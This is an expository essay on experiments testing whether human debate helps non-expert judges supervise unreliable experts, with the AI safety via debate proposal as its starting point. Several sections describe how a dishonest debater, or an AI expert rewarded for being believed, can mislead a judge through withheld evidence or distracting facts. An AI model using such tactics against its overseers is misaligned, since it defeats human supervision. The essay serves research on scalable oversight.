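# How much human debate improves on guessing and on a single interested expert

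## What is being compared, and how the gain is measured

In a debate, two informed speakers argue for opposite answers to a question, each trying to win, and a judge who lacks their knowledge and cannot check the answer alone picks one. Trials in the United States and the United Kingdom work similarly, on the theory that two committed advocates will bring out the best evidence. Experimenters have measured how often judges pick the right answer after a debate. The apparent gain depends heavily on whether they compare debate with guessing, with the judge's unaided opinion, or with a single expert arguing for one side.

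In the science-fiction story "The Cool War", a Russian agent named Pashkov sells small arms to two Cubans. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges, for example, whether he did this because he wanted a scapegoat for his own plans, which is the correct answer, or because he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. The judges had not read the story and saw only what people who had read it chose to tell them or quote.

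One judge heard two readers argue, one for each answer. The judge began at 50% for each answer and put 70% on the wrong one after the opening statements. The reader defending the scapegoat answer quoted a line in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, taken from the Cubans, in a stolen car, and pointed out that this happens after the sale. The opponent never contested it. After three rounds the judge put 99% on the right answer.

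Another judge heard only one reader, who had drawn the wrong answer to defend. The judge was suspicious and asked for evidence for the other answer, then for the story's opening and closing lines. Over eleven speeches, the reader quoted a great deal and admitted that the police catch the Cubans with the arms, but never mentioned the stolen car. The judge gave up, putting 60% on the wrong answer and remarking that the reader might be hiding something. A judge with no help would have had only two plausible answers to choose between, and both of these judges rated them equally likely at the start.

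Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts because they were striking, so the contrast is sharper than usual. Over the whole experiment, judges chose correctly in 84% of the two-reader sessions and 74% of the one-reader sessions.

### Debate and discussion

Each debater is assigned an answer and keeps it to the end. The honest debater is the one assigned the correct answer, and the dishonest debater is the one assigned the wrong answer. These labels refer only to the assigned positions, not to character. Michael and colleagues record at least one honest debater who lied on purpose, thinking it would help. The information gap is whatever the debaters can see or know that the judge cannot. In the Pashkov case, it is the whole story except the quoted lines.

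In a discussion, people have no assigned sides. They look for an answer together and may change their minds. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) shows how this differs from a debate, using an argument about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. If Alice then says Hawaii would be better still, a discussion has made progress, but in a debate she has lost, because Bob's suggestion was enough to beat the answer she was defending.

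In a discussion, the people who argue also decide, so there is no separate judge whose accuracy could be measured. The natural comparison is with what the members thought before they talked. Findings about committees and discussion groups are therefore only indirect evidence about debate.

### Three things to compare a debate with

Chance accuracy is the share of right answers that random guessing would produce. It is 50% with two options and 25% with four. Beating this low bar shows that something in the session, or in the question itself, pointed towards the right answer.

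Unaided accuracy is the share of right answers that judges give before they hear any argument. It often differs from the accuracy of random guessing. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, a study of people and programs judging debates between AI systems, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) showed some judges only the question and the two answers. The human judges were right 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. They knew nothing about the stories the questions were based on, so they evidently ruled out some wrong answers because they sounded wrong.

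Unaided accuracy can also fall below chance because of how researchers choose their questions. Most of the story questions in this literature come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a collection built from texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words. Five people tried each question with 45 seconds to search the text, and if most of them got it wrong, the question went into the "hard" half. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) then cut the four options to two. One of its rules for choosing which wrong option to keep was that at least three of the five timed readers had chosen it, so at most two of the five had answered such a question correctly. Similar readers given the same 45 seconds and only those two options would probably score below 50%.

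"Unaided" also covers several situations. Khan and colleagues gave their unaided judges no text, while Parrish and colleagues gave theirs 90 seconds with the full story, so gains over these two baselines are not directly comparable.

The single interested expert is the most demanding of the three comparisons in most experiments, and the most informative about what an opponent is worth. Its usual form is consultancy. One informed speaker, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time, while the judge asks questions and then decides. Accuracy in consultancy is the plain average of two figures:

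accuracy = ½ × (accuracy when the consultant defends the right answer + accuracy when the consultant defends the wrong one)

If judges are right 90% of the time with an honest consultant and 60% with a dishonest one, consultancy scores 75%. A judge who always believes the consultant scores 100% with honest ones and 0% with dishonest ones, which averages to 50%, the same as random guessing.

To keep the comparison fair, experimenters also hold the amount of reading constant. Michael and colleagues let a consultant write twice as much per turn as a debater, so that consultancy and debate rounds had the same maximum length. Khan and colleagues likewise limited a consultant's argument to 300 words and a debater's to 150.

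Consultancy is a harsh test because the expert defends the right answer only half the time, and real advisers are presumably right more often. Michael and colleagues intended this, since they wanted a worst case. In open consultancy, a gentler version, the expert chooses which answer to defend. Accuracy then depends partly on how often the expert chooses correctly, so a good result may reflect the expert's choice as much as the judge's discernment.

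The measured gain from debate depends on what it is compared with. Suppose, as an invented example, that judges who hear debates get 70 questions right out of 100. Guessing would get 50 right, so the gain over chance is 20 percentage points. If similar judges shown only the questions also get 70 right, because the wrong answers are easy to spot, debate adds nothing. With more tempting wrong answers, the unaided judges might get only 40 right, and the same 70 would be a gain of 30 points. If judges who hear a consultant get 66 right, adding an opponent gains 4 points, regardless of the other two comparisons.

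Parrish and colleagues found something close to this. Their judges saw the story alone, the story with quotations picked out by the two arguers, or the story with both the quotations and the written arguments. Judges with the story alone did worst, judges with everything did better, and judges with quotations but no arguments did best, so any help came from the quotations. Without the quotations-only group, the result would have looked like a success for argument.

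### The ceiling, and the share of the possible gain

Judges cannot be expected to score 100% on questions whose answer key contains mistakes. The ceiling is the highest accuracy possible given the errors and ambiguities in the question set, and researchers have to estimate it.

Pang and colleagues gave a sample of finished questions to three new readers with unlimited time. The majority of the three agreed with the answer key on 89.1% of the hard questions. Michael and colleagues used only hard questions on which every earlier untimed reader had agreed with the key, so they expected a higher ceiling on accuracy. After each debate they asked the debaters, who knew the story, whether the key was correct. The debaters called about one answer in ten a toss-up and another 3% more wrong than right. Counting a toss-up as half a right answer, Michael and colleagues put the ceiling at about 92.5%.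 They add that it may be higher, because a debater who thinks the key is wrong can sometimes guess what the question writer had in mind.

With a ceiling in hand one can ask how much of the distance from guessing to the best possible score the judges covered:

share of the possible gain achieved = (accuracy − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

If judges were right 75% of the time on two-option questions with a ceiling of 95%, their share would be (75 − 50) / (95 − 50), or 56%. Guessing gives 0%, reaching the ceiling gives 100%, and doing worse than guessing gives a negative share. The measure is useful mainly for comparing experiments with different numbers of options. On four-option questions with the same ceiling, judges who were right 75% of the time would have a share of (75 − 25) / (95 − 25), or 71%, which is a better performance even though the raw percentage is the same.

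This share has two weaknesses. First, it depends on the ceiling, which is often a rough estimate. In the two-option example, lowering the ceiling from 95% to 90% raises the share from 56% to 63%, even though the judges' accuracy hasn't changed. Second, it is measured from chance, so it includes whatever the judges could have worked out alone. If their unaided accuracy was 60%, they had covered 22% of the distance from chance to the 95% ceiling before the debate.

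### How far to trust a percentage

Most experiments with human debaters are small, so the accuracy they measure can be far from the true accuracy by chance. Researchers usually express this uncertainty with a range called a 95% interval. If they repeated the study many times and computed the interval each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

The simplest way to calculate the interval for a proportion uses the standard error, which measures how much the proportion would typically vary from one repetition to the next. If *p* is the share of right answers and *n* is the number of judgements, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below *p* to 1.96 standard errors above it.

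With 75 right answers out of 100, the standard error is the square root of 0.75 × 0.25 / 100, or 0.043. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.085, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 66.5% to 83.5%. For 100 judgements, the margin is about 10 points either way when accuracy is near 50%, and about 7 when it is near 85%. Judges need roughly 60 right out of 100 before the interval excludes guessing. Halving the margin takes four times as many judgements.

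The interval from 66.5% to 83.5% is wide, at 17 points, and it gets wider when expressed as a share of the possible gain. With a ceiling of 95%, that share is anywhere from 37% to 74%.

Differences between two conditions are harder to pin down, because both percentages are uncertain. If 100 debates give 80% and 100 consultancies give 70%, the margin of error on the 10-point difference is about 12 points, so the interval includes zero. With about 145 judgements in each condition, the interval would just exclude zero. Many of the gains in this field are about 10 points, so an experiment with a hundred or so sessions that finds no difference may have missed a real one.

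The simple formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. It would give a judge who is right 30 times out of 30 an interval from 100% to 100%, which is absurd. A better formula, developed by the statistician Edwin Wilson, gives roughly 89% to 100%.

All of these calculations also assume that the judgements are independent, which they rarely are. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they drew several questions from each story, held more than one debate on some questions, and had a changing pool of 19 people who served as both judges and debaters. If 100 judgements came from ten judges, each of whom was either always right or always wrong, the experiment would in effect have ten observations, and the correct interval would be about three times as wide as the one the formula gives.

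### Where the question came from

In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. They worried that people would soon want help from these systems on tasks too complicated for a person to check. In a debate, two AI systems see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system said the most useful true things, and that system wins while the other loses. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they thought should be tested in each setting.

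They had not tested debate on people. Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits, and the judge was a program that saw only the few pixels the debaters revealed. With six pixels, debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Because AI systems could not yet argue in ordinary language, Irving and Askell (2019) proposed in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that people could play every part in a debate. They had tried this informally. In one game, two people argued over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, and the judge could check a single pixel from each side. The honest player usually won. In a debate between experts on a question in theoretical computer science, the lay judge believed the liar because of a misunderstanding of the question that the honest expert never noticed.

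They used these trials to draw up conditions for a fair test. The experimenter must know the true answer in order to score the result. The wrong answer must be plausible, and the debaters must know more than the judge. The full proof should be too long to fit in the debate, since otherwise one speaker could write it out. The judge needs some facts to check, because two people who saw a coin land cannot usefully debate the result before someone who did not. The liar's manner or slow replies should not give him away. The story experiments fit these conditions well. Michael and colleagues held back each round's speeches until both were in, because dishonest debaters tended to take longer.

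The condition that the dishonest debater be skilled is much harder to meet. Irving and Askell wanted to know whether honesty is the winning strategy, and debates with amateurs who lie badly cannot show that. A practised liar might do better, and experimenters can never be sure they have found the best liar.

They also expected a ranking of methods to hold up better than any absolute score. One form of debate may still beat another when the debaters are more skilled and the questions harder, even if the accuracy figures change. Consultancy came later, with the story experiments, and made such a ranking possible. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the research since 2018, credits his group's study with introducing it. A judge who guesses would be right 50% of the time in either debate or consultancy, so the gap in accuracy between them measures what the second speaker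 adds.

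## What one interested expert can tell a judge, and what an opponent adds

How much a second speaker adds depends on what the first would have told the judge without an opponent. Suppose a woman wants to know whether a used car was ever in a crash. She can ask the salesman, whose job is to say it wasn't. She can ask a mechanic who may give either answer but collects his fee only if she believes him. Or she can ask a friend who knows cars and gains nothing either way. All three may know the same things about the car.

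The consultant in the story experiments is like the salesman, except that a coin flip decides which answer he defends. Any accuracy above 50% comes from the judge's own questions and suspicions, so an opponent could still improve it considerably.

The friend is a disinterested expert, and a judge who trusts her is right as often as she is. If she is right about 95% of cars, a debate is only worth the trouble if it brings the judge above 95%. Judges who heard two readers argue about a story were right 84% of the time. Debate therefore has little to offer someone who knows they have such a friend, and is better suited to people who can't tell the friend from the salesman.

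### An expert who picks the answer

The mechanic, in an open consultancy, is harder to rank. Roger (2024) argues in *Open consultancy* that the mechanic is sometimes a better source than a debate, and that researchers should compare debate with him instead of with the salesman. Roger is writing about AI systems that know more than the people they advise and may try to mislead them, but the reasoning applies to any expert whose reward depends on being believed.

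In his scheme the expert picks an answer and justifies it. A judge who can't check the answer estimates the probability that it is right, and that probability is the expert's reward. Over many questions the expert learns to pick whichever answer is easier to defend. If true answers are easier to defend, even an expert with no regard for the truth ends up giving them. After this training the judge just takes the expert's answer.

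*C* is how convincing the best case for the correct answer is, and *W* is how convincing the best case for the wrong answer is. If the expert knows both numbers, open consultancy gives the right answer whenever *C* > *W*. Ordinary consultancy also requires the judge to know how convincing a correct answer should sound, because she hears only one case. When *W* > *C*, an expert who wants to mislead her can do so every time, while random assignment would still give her an even chance. Roger rightly answers that a judge who knew she was facing such a question should toss a coin instead of consulting anyone, but she usually won't know.

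Roger goes further and describes cases in which open consultancy beats debate. In the first, true answers are slightly easier to defend on average, but the judge's reaction to any particular argument depends mostly on luck, which the expert can't foresee. Suppose the true side is ahead by one point on average, and luck shifts that gap by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of ten points. The judge in a debate then picks the true side about 54% of the time. The lone expert has to choose a side before he knows how the judge will react, and the true side always gives him the better chance, so open consultancy is right every time.

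In the second case, the expert must support an answer with quotations and doesn't know that the judge reads only Spanish. A Spanish quotation for the right answer convinces her completely, and any other quotation leaves her at 50%. If 2% of the decisive passages are in Spanish, debate is right 51% of the time. The lone expert doesn't know which passages she can read, so he defends the right answer every time in case she can read the decisive one.

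The last case concerns questions that require a long calculation, such as whether a complicated mathematical statement is true. An expert who can choose which answer to defend can do the calculation in front of the judge and then adopt the result. A debater with an assigned answer has no reason to start the calculation, since half the time the result will contradict the answer he must defend.

In the first of these models, Roger assumes that putting two arguments side by side leaves each as convincing as before, which he himself calls unrealistic. A critic replying under the post objected that an argument's convincingness depends on the procedure. A lay judge might accept a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational, or one that it is irrational, if she saw only that proof. If she sees both, she has to reject one, and each debater will tell her where to look in the other's proof.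 So nothing guarantees that the truth is easier to defend when nobody answers back. This objection seems right. The debaters in Roger's first two models never reply to each other, which leaves out most of what debate has to offer.

One of the researchers behind the debate experiments argued in the same discussion that debaters could choose their answers too, with one defending the answer most likely to win and the other the runner-up, so the freedom to choose is not unique to the lone expert. Roger largely accepted this. In the post, he had estimated a 70% chance that open consultancy with a trained AI expert would beat both debate and ordinary consultancy on the QuALITY story questions.

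Roger describes ordinary consultancy as roughly a one-round debate with one side deleted at random, which makes it easy for debate to beat. The researcher defended it on the grounds that random assignment keeps the scores comparable. If an expert is already right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to him without listening, so her score doesn't show what she learned. Starting every procedure at 50% makes it possible to see how much she learned.

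Comparing debate with ordinary consultancy shows what an opponent contributes. Someone choosing between two advocates and one adviser who is free to make up his own mind needs a comparison with open consultancy, since a win over ordinary consultancy is only weak evidence for choosing the advocates.

### What a sceptic can learn from one side

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, the economists Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that one interested party can be enough to bring out all the relevant information if the decision maker is shrewd, knows which facts matter and knows what the party wants. Competition between interested parties, which is conventionally believed to bring out this information, may then be unnecessary.

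An invented example illustrates the reasoning. Every car on a lot has an inspection certificate with a grade from 1 to 5, which the salesman can show or withhold. If the grade is 5, he shows it, so a buyer who sees no certificate can infer a grade of 4 at most. A salesman with a 4 then shows his certificate too, because otherwise the buyer will assume his car is somewhere between 1 and 4. The same logic applies to 3 and then to 2, until only a salesman with a 1 has nothing to gain by showing the certificate. A buyer who assumes the lowest grade whenever she isn't shown a certificate will therefore learn the grade of every car.

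This works only under strong assumptions. The most important is that the salesman can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. If he can print his own certificates, a 5 proves nothing. He must also have a certificate, and the buyer must know that he has one. Otherwise he might be silent because he has nothing to show. Showing it must cost him nothing. She must know that he wants a high price, and she must think of the certificate in the first place.

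Milgrom and Roberts found that when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition between them reduces or even removes the decision maker's need for prior knowledge and shrewdness. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's restatement, all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, some speaker wants it known. Two salesmen for the same manufacturer will keep quiet about a faulty gearbox, but a rival manufacturer's salesman will mention it. Without such opposition, competition alone is generally not enough for an unsophisticated or ill-informed decision maker, and in some settings she needs both competition and scepticism.

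The judge who got the Pashkov question wrong was sceptical enough, but nobody who hasn't read the story would think to ask about a stolen car. A judge can hold an omission against a speaker only if she knows what was left out. An opponent who has read the story can bring up the car without being asked.

A speaker who admits some unfavourable facts may still be hiding others. *Strategic Argumentation*, an economics paper on biased experts, gives the example of an advertisement for the database program dBase IV that said the product cost more than its competitors and handled errors worse. The Pashkov consultant likewise conceded that the police catch the Cubans, but didn't mention the car.

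If the judge can be sure that quotations from a story are genuine, they are close to evidence that a speaker can withhold but not forge. The 1986 results therefore apply to the quotations but not to the arguments about them, because a debater can claim anything about what a line means. In the study by Parrish and colleagues, judges did best when they had only the quotations.

### Who should have had proof, and who will look for it

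A judge may still learn something when neither side proves its case. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared an arbitrator who hears two opposed parties with one who investigates alone. Shin found the adversarial procedure strictly better, even when the lone investigator is on average as well informed as the parties. The advantage comes from the burden of proof, which lets the arbitrator rule against the party that should have been able to prove its case.

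In a simplified, invented version, a garage and a customer dispute whether the garage replaced a part, and each is right half the time. Both can withhold proof but not forge it. If the garage did the work, it can prove this 90% of the time, because it keeps invoices. If it didn't, the customer can prove that 30% of the time. When neither offers proof, the garage probably didn't do the work, since a garage that is right lacks proof only 10% of the time, while a customer who is right lacks it 70% of the time. The arbitrator therefore finds for the customer. This gives the correct result in every case where the customer is right and in 90% of cases where the garage is right, for an average of 95%.

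An investigator who discovers the truth 60% of the time, the average for the two parties, and otherwise tosses a coin is right 80% of the time. The gap closes if both parties are equally likely to hold proof, because their joint silence then favors neither side. The arbitrator also needs to know roughly how likely each party is to have proof. An arbitrator who mistook which party was more likely to have it, and so ruled for the garage when neither produced proof, would be right only 65% of the time.

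Shin's parties already have their evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked who will look for evidence when searching takes effort and the person paying can't see how hard anyone searched. Suppose the payer rewards a single investigator for evidence that changes the decision. Once he finds something for one side, he has little reason to search for the other, because a second find could cancel the first and leave the decision unchanged. Two advocates, each paid when his own side wins, don't face that conflict.

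The model depends on the assumption that the decision maker can commit in advance to paying according to the outcome, as Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) point out in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*. A later extension, *Partisan Advocates*, also allows payment for the information itself, and partisans still cost less to hire than impartial agents. In the story experiments, both debaters have the whole text, so there is less to search for. But finding one telling line in twenty pages still takes work, and wanting to win gives debaters a reason to do it.

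Not all the economic research favours advocates. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares a court that relies on the most favourable piece of evidence from each party with a neutral investigator who uses the average of a sample. The parties have better information than the investigator, but two extreme items can be a poor summary of a large body of evidence, so neither procedure is better in all cases. The ranking depends on what the evidence looks like and how the court combines it.

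### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A question has two answers. The true side has a convincing quotation with probability *T* = 0.8, and the false side has a misleading but convincing one with probability *F* = 0.4.

First, the judge hears one expert with an assigned answer. She believes him if he shows a quotation and picks the other answer if he doesn't. When he defends the true answer, she is right 80% of the time. When he defends the false one, she is right whenever he has no quotation, which is 60% of the time. Her average accuracy is 70%.

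Next, she hears two experts. If only one of them has a quotation she believes that one, and otherwise she tosses a coin.

| Who has a quotation | How often | Judge's choice | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the true side | 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% | the true side | 48% |
| Only the false side | 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% | the false side | 0% |
| Both sides | 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% | coin toss | 16% |
| Neither side | 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% | coin toss | 6% |
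| All questions | 100% | | 70% |

The judge is again right 70% of the time. Her accuracy is ½ + (*T* − *F*)/2 in both procedures, so adding the opponent doesn't improve it, even though she uses the best rules for someone who knows *T* and *F*. On average, she had already learned as much from the lone expert's failure to show a quotation as she would have from the opponent's quotation.

Adding an opponent gives the judge a better idea of when to trust her own verdict. When only one side has a quotation, she is right 86% of the time, and otherwise she knows she is guessing. That could help if she is free to set a question aside.

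The other change is that an opponent helps gullible judges. A judge who always believes a lone expert, with or without a quotation, scores 50% in consultancy, but she scores 70% in a debate if she follows the two-expert rule. In consultancy she treats an unsupported answer like a supported one, and comparing the two experts' answers corrects this error. Rivalry between the experts replaces scepticism in the judge, as in Milgrom and Roberts, so a gain over consultancy may reflect how trusting the judges were.

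So far the two experts have only displayed their quotations. Suppose each can also attack the other's, and the judge ignores any discredited quotation. The honest debater refutes a false quotation with probability *r* = 0.75, for instance by supplying the sentence that follows it, and the dishonest debater discredits a true one with probability *s* = 0.1. A convincing true quotation now survives on 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of questions and a convincing false one on 0.4 × 0.25 = 10%. Accuracy rises to ½ + (0.72 − 0.10)/2, or 81%.

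The gain of 11 points is

(*rF* − *sT*)/2

Debate helps a sceptical judge only if *rF* is larger than *sT*. Since true quotations are twice as common as false ones here, refutation has to succeed more than twice as often against false quotations as against true ones. If it succeeded half the time against both, the gain would be (0.2 − 0.4)/2, and debate would lower the judge's accuracy from 70% to 60%.

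An expert who chooses his answer is harder to score. If only one side has a quotation, he might always pick that side. He is then right 92% of the time if he always tells the truth on the other 44% of questions, and 48% of the time if he always lies on them. Debate's 81% falls between those figures, so debate could do better or worse than this expert, which is roughly the state of the dispute over open consultancy.

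### Why a lie might be easier to refute than to tell

The case for debate therefore rests on a difference between *r* and *s*. Irving and colleagues make this their central claim: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The claim assumes that the opponent knows what is wrong with the lie and can say so in the space available. It also assumes that the judge recognises the flaw when she hears it and is not taken in by an equally confident attack on the truth.

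The first premise holds fairly well when both debaters have read the same story. It failed in Irving and Askell's computer science debate, where the honest expert overlooked a misunderstanding. An argument can also be so long that nobody finds its hidden flaw.

Irving and colleagues illustrate what an opponent adds with an argument about counting. Alice says how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number. The judge can't count them all, but Alice must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is false, the figure for at least one half must be false too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice splits that half again, and Bob picks again, until they reach a single number and the judge checks whether it is prime. A range of about a million numbers takes 20 halvings, and each doubling of the range adds only one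 more.

The same idea gives a theoretical measure of what an opponent adds. Suppose the judge is a simple program *H* that can only do quick checks. Alone, it can answer questions it can work out quickly. With one helper who supplies a proof *x*, it can also confirm any answer that has a short proof. Computer scientists write this as ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*), meaning that some *x* makes the check on question *q* succeed. With an opponent who may reply *y*, the condition becomes ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), meaning that Alice has a statement that passes the check whatever the reply. As the number of turns grows, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. These include finding perfect play in many long board games.

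The theorem requires perfect debaters and a judge who never makes a mistake on the final check. In the worked example that would mean *r* = 1 and *s* = 0. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and say that debate with human judges needs extensive testing.

Their holiday example shows how the last premise can fail. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the express service takes only two weeks. A judge who decided right after Alice's objection would have rejected a good answer because of an incomplete point. In their scheme, the debate continues until one debater no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind. With a fixed number of rounds, a human judge may have to decide before that point.

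### Debates that fail even when nobody lies

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a small mathematical model called feature debate to find out when the better-supported answer wins. The world is a long list of facts, or features, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. Over *N* rounds, each debater reveals *N* features. The judge knows how likely each feature was beforehand and updates her opinion correctly, but ignores the fact that the debaters choose what to show her.

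The debaters may be selective, but they can't misstate a feature. Kovařík and Carey justify this by arguing that a debater would not benefit from lying if the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check and punish it. This assumes the judge can recognise a lie, so the model mainly tests whether the honest debater can make the case in time.

If the answer depends on no more than *N* features, the honest debater can reveal them all and the true answer wins. If it depends on even one more feature, the debate can end with an error of 1 in the worst case and ½ on average, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible error. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question on which debate can go wrong.

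Some questions are unfair to one side. Suppose the honest debater says that ten statements are all true, and the judge thinks each has an even chance of being true. In five rounds, the honest debater can establish five of them, while the dishonest debater talks about something irrelevant. The judge sides with the dishonest debater, because the judge sees only a 1 in 32 chance that the remaining five are all true.

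A judge with some of the scepticism that Milgrom and Roberts describe would do much better here. She would ask why the opponent, who knows all ten, hasn't pointed to a false one when that would take only one turn. His silence is strong evidence that none is false, so the judge's naivety contributes as much to the failure as the question does.

Other questions can't be answered until the judge knows every fact. Suppose the question is whether an odd or an even number of statements on a list are true. Each new fact can flip the answer, so a judge who has seen all but one of the statements knows no more about the answer than when she started. But if she expects the unseen statements to be false, she becomes confident after every speech and changes her mind whenever someone reveals another true statement.

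The halving trick from the prime-counting debate would fix this too. If a debater had to commit to "odd" or "even" for each half of the list, ten challenges would be enough to narrow 1,024 statements to one. Feature debate doesn't allow such claims, and Kovařík and Carey think that letting debaters make high-level claims and holding them to those claims is probably critical to making debate work.

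Their remaining example, distracting evidence, is a more serious problem for the claim that refuting is easier than lying. The dishonest debater reveals a fact that looks fatal to the true answer but has an innocent explanation. For example, he reveals that a witness was in Paris that morning, and the honest debater spends a turn explaining that the witness flew home at noon. If each distraction takes one turn to raise and several to explain away, the dishonest debater can use up the whole debate using only true facts. An equal word limit can favour him, because explaining a distraction takes more words than raising one.

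Even ordinary pros and cons can mislead a judge if the debate is short. When pieces of evidence are independent, their effects on the odds multiply, and each debater does best by choosing his strongest arguments. Suppose the true answer has twenty modest arguments in its favour, each doubling the odds, and the false one has two strong arguments, each multiplying the odds against the truth by eight. A judge who starts at even odds is at 16 to 1 for the wrong answer after hearing two arguments from each side. After six rounds she is back at even odds, and after ten she is at 16 to 1 for the right answer. In Kovařík and Carey's terms, the error depends on the difference between the evidence each side has left unused.

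They also suggest swapping the order of the speakers as a check. If this changes the result a lot, the debate is probably poor at finding the truth. In their model, the debater who speaks last has an advantage because nobody can answer him, and the larger this advantage is, the weaker the debate's best possible guarantee against error. The check can't be used on the debates run by Michael and colleagues, because their simultaneous speeches remove the last speaker's advantage within each round.

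## Human debaters and a text the judge cannot read

An opponent helps a sceptical judge only if debaters are good enough at refuting false evidence without discrediting true evidence, and we can't work out by algebra whether real people are that good. A group based at New York University published three experiments on this question in 2022 and 2023. People played every part, and all the questions came from the QuALITY stories. In the first two experiments, written arguments didn't help. In the third, the researchers hid the story from the judge and let the debaters keep arguing. Judges did about ten points better with two debaters than with one consultant.

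### One argument for each answer

Parrish and colleagues started with the simplest version of debate, in which each side writes once and neither replies. They hired 14 experienced writers through the freelancing website Upwork. A writer read a whole story, then defended one of two answers to each question in at most 500 characters (roughly 80 words), plus one to three quotations of up to 250 characters each. Nobody told the writers which answers were correct. They earned 10 cents whenever a judge picked a correct answer they had defended and 50 cents for a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

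One story is about Si Pond, a retired space pilot, and the question was what showed his humility. The correct answer is that he had no idea people in a fashionable bar would treat him as a celebrity. The wrong answer is his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted lines in which Si would have liked something more tangible than a watch and did not want a higher standard of living. The lines are genuine and make him sound modest, but the judge has to decide which answer fits better, and no single quotation settles that.

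The judges were 194 workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, who had all passed a reading test. They had 90 seconds with the complete story on the screen. Depending on the condition, they saw the story alone, with quotations for both answers, or with both the quotations and the arguments. Three people judged each question in each condition, and nobody judged the same question in two conditions.

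A wrong option could qualify for the experiment in two ways. Either most of QuALITY's hurried readers had chosen it, or most of the readers who knew the whole story had named it the most tempting wrong answer. About half the options met both tests. Parrish and colleagues give the judges' accuracy separately for each group:

| How the wrong option qualified | Story alone | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
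|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Full readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

In every group, judges who saw arguments as well as quotations did worse than judges who saw quotations alone, by 1.6 to 4.6 points. The published set has a pair of arguments for each of 1,472 questions, which at three judges per question makes about 4,400 judgements per condition. If these judgements were independent, the margin of error on a difference between two conditions would be about 2 points. They weren't, so the true margin is wider, but an experiment this large is very unlikely to have missed a ten-point gain from the arguments.

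The first column shows judges scoring around 70% on options that had fooled most hurried readers, which is surprising because one might have expected a score below 50%. Parrish and colleagues suggest that having 90 seconds instead of 45, and two options instead of four, made it easier to search the story for the answer. They admit that this doesn't explain why judges did best on the options that had fooled hurried readers. Because these judges did well without help, a debate had less room to improve their scores.

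Lack of time probably doesn't explain the result, since limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds produced almost the same accuracy in pilot runs. Another possible explanation is mistrust. Of 91 judges who answered a survey, 51 had chosen to use the arguments, while 21 had ignored them from the start or given up on them after being misled. Ignoring the arguments didn't make judges measurably more or less accurate, which is what one would expect if the arguments contained little useful information. Judges were also slightly more likely to choose an answer supported by a longer argument or more quotations, even though arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long.

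Parrish and colleagues thought the more important problem might be that neither debater responded to the other's argument, so a misleading argument went unrefuted unless the judge happened to find the flaw herself.

### A round of rebuttals

The next step was to let each side respond to the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid professional writers to rebut the existing arguments.

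One question was about the main concern of an alien ship that has trapped a group of people. The correct answer is that the ship wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer adds that these masters are bounty hunters. A debater defended the wrong answer by pointing out that the masters want their captives undamaged, as bounty hunters would. In the rebuttal, a debater said that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quoted the ship explaining that its masters only wish to question and examine the passengers. A debater rebutting the argument for the correct answer accused it of hiding the masters' ill intent, and quoted a character who says they are caught "like rabbits in a snare".

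This time the judges were better and had more time. The researchers hired 32 freelancers, kept the 16 who did best in a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes per judgement with the story available. Judges in every condition saw quotations, and in one condition they also read the arguments, gave a first verdict, then read the rebuttals and gave a second. They answered on a seven-point slider whose midpoint meant "abstain", and the pay made it worth abstaining unless they were at least 60% sure.

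After the rebuttals, the judges with arguments were right 72.2% of the time, wrong 20.7% and abstained on the rest. Judges with only the quotations were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. Leaving out the abstentions, judges with arguments were right 78% of the time and judges with only the quotations 81%. Parrish and colleagues then changed the pay so that abstaining was the better choice below 75% confidence, and both groups were right on 83% of the questions they chose to answer. None of these differences was statistically significant. The rebuttals barely changed accuracy under the original pay, since judges with arguments had been right 72.8% of the time before reading them.

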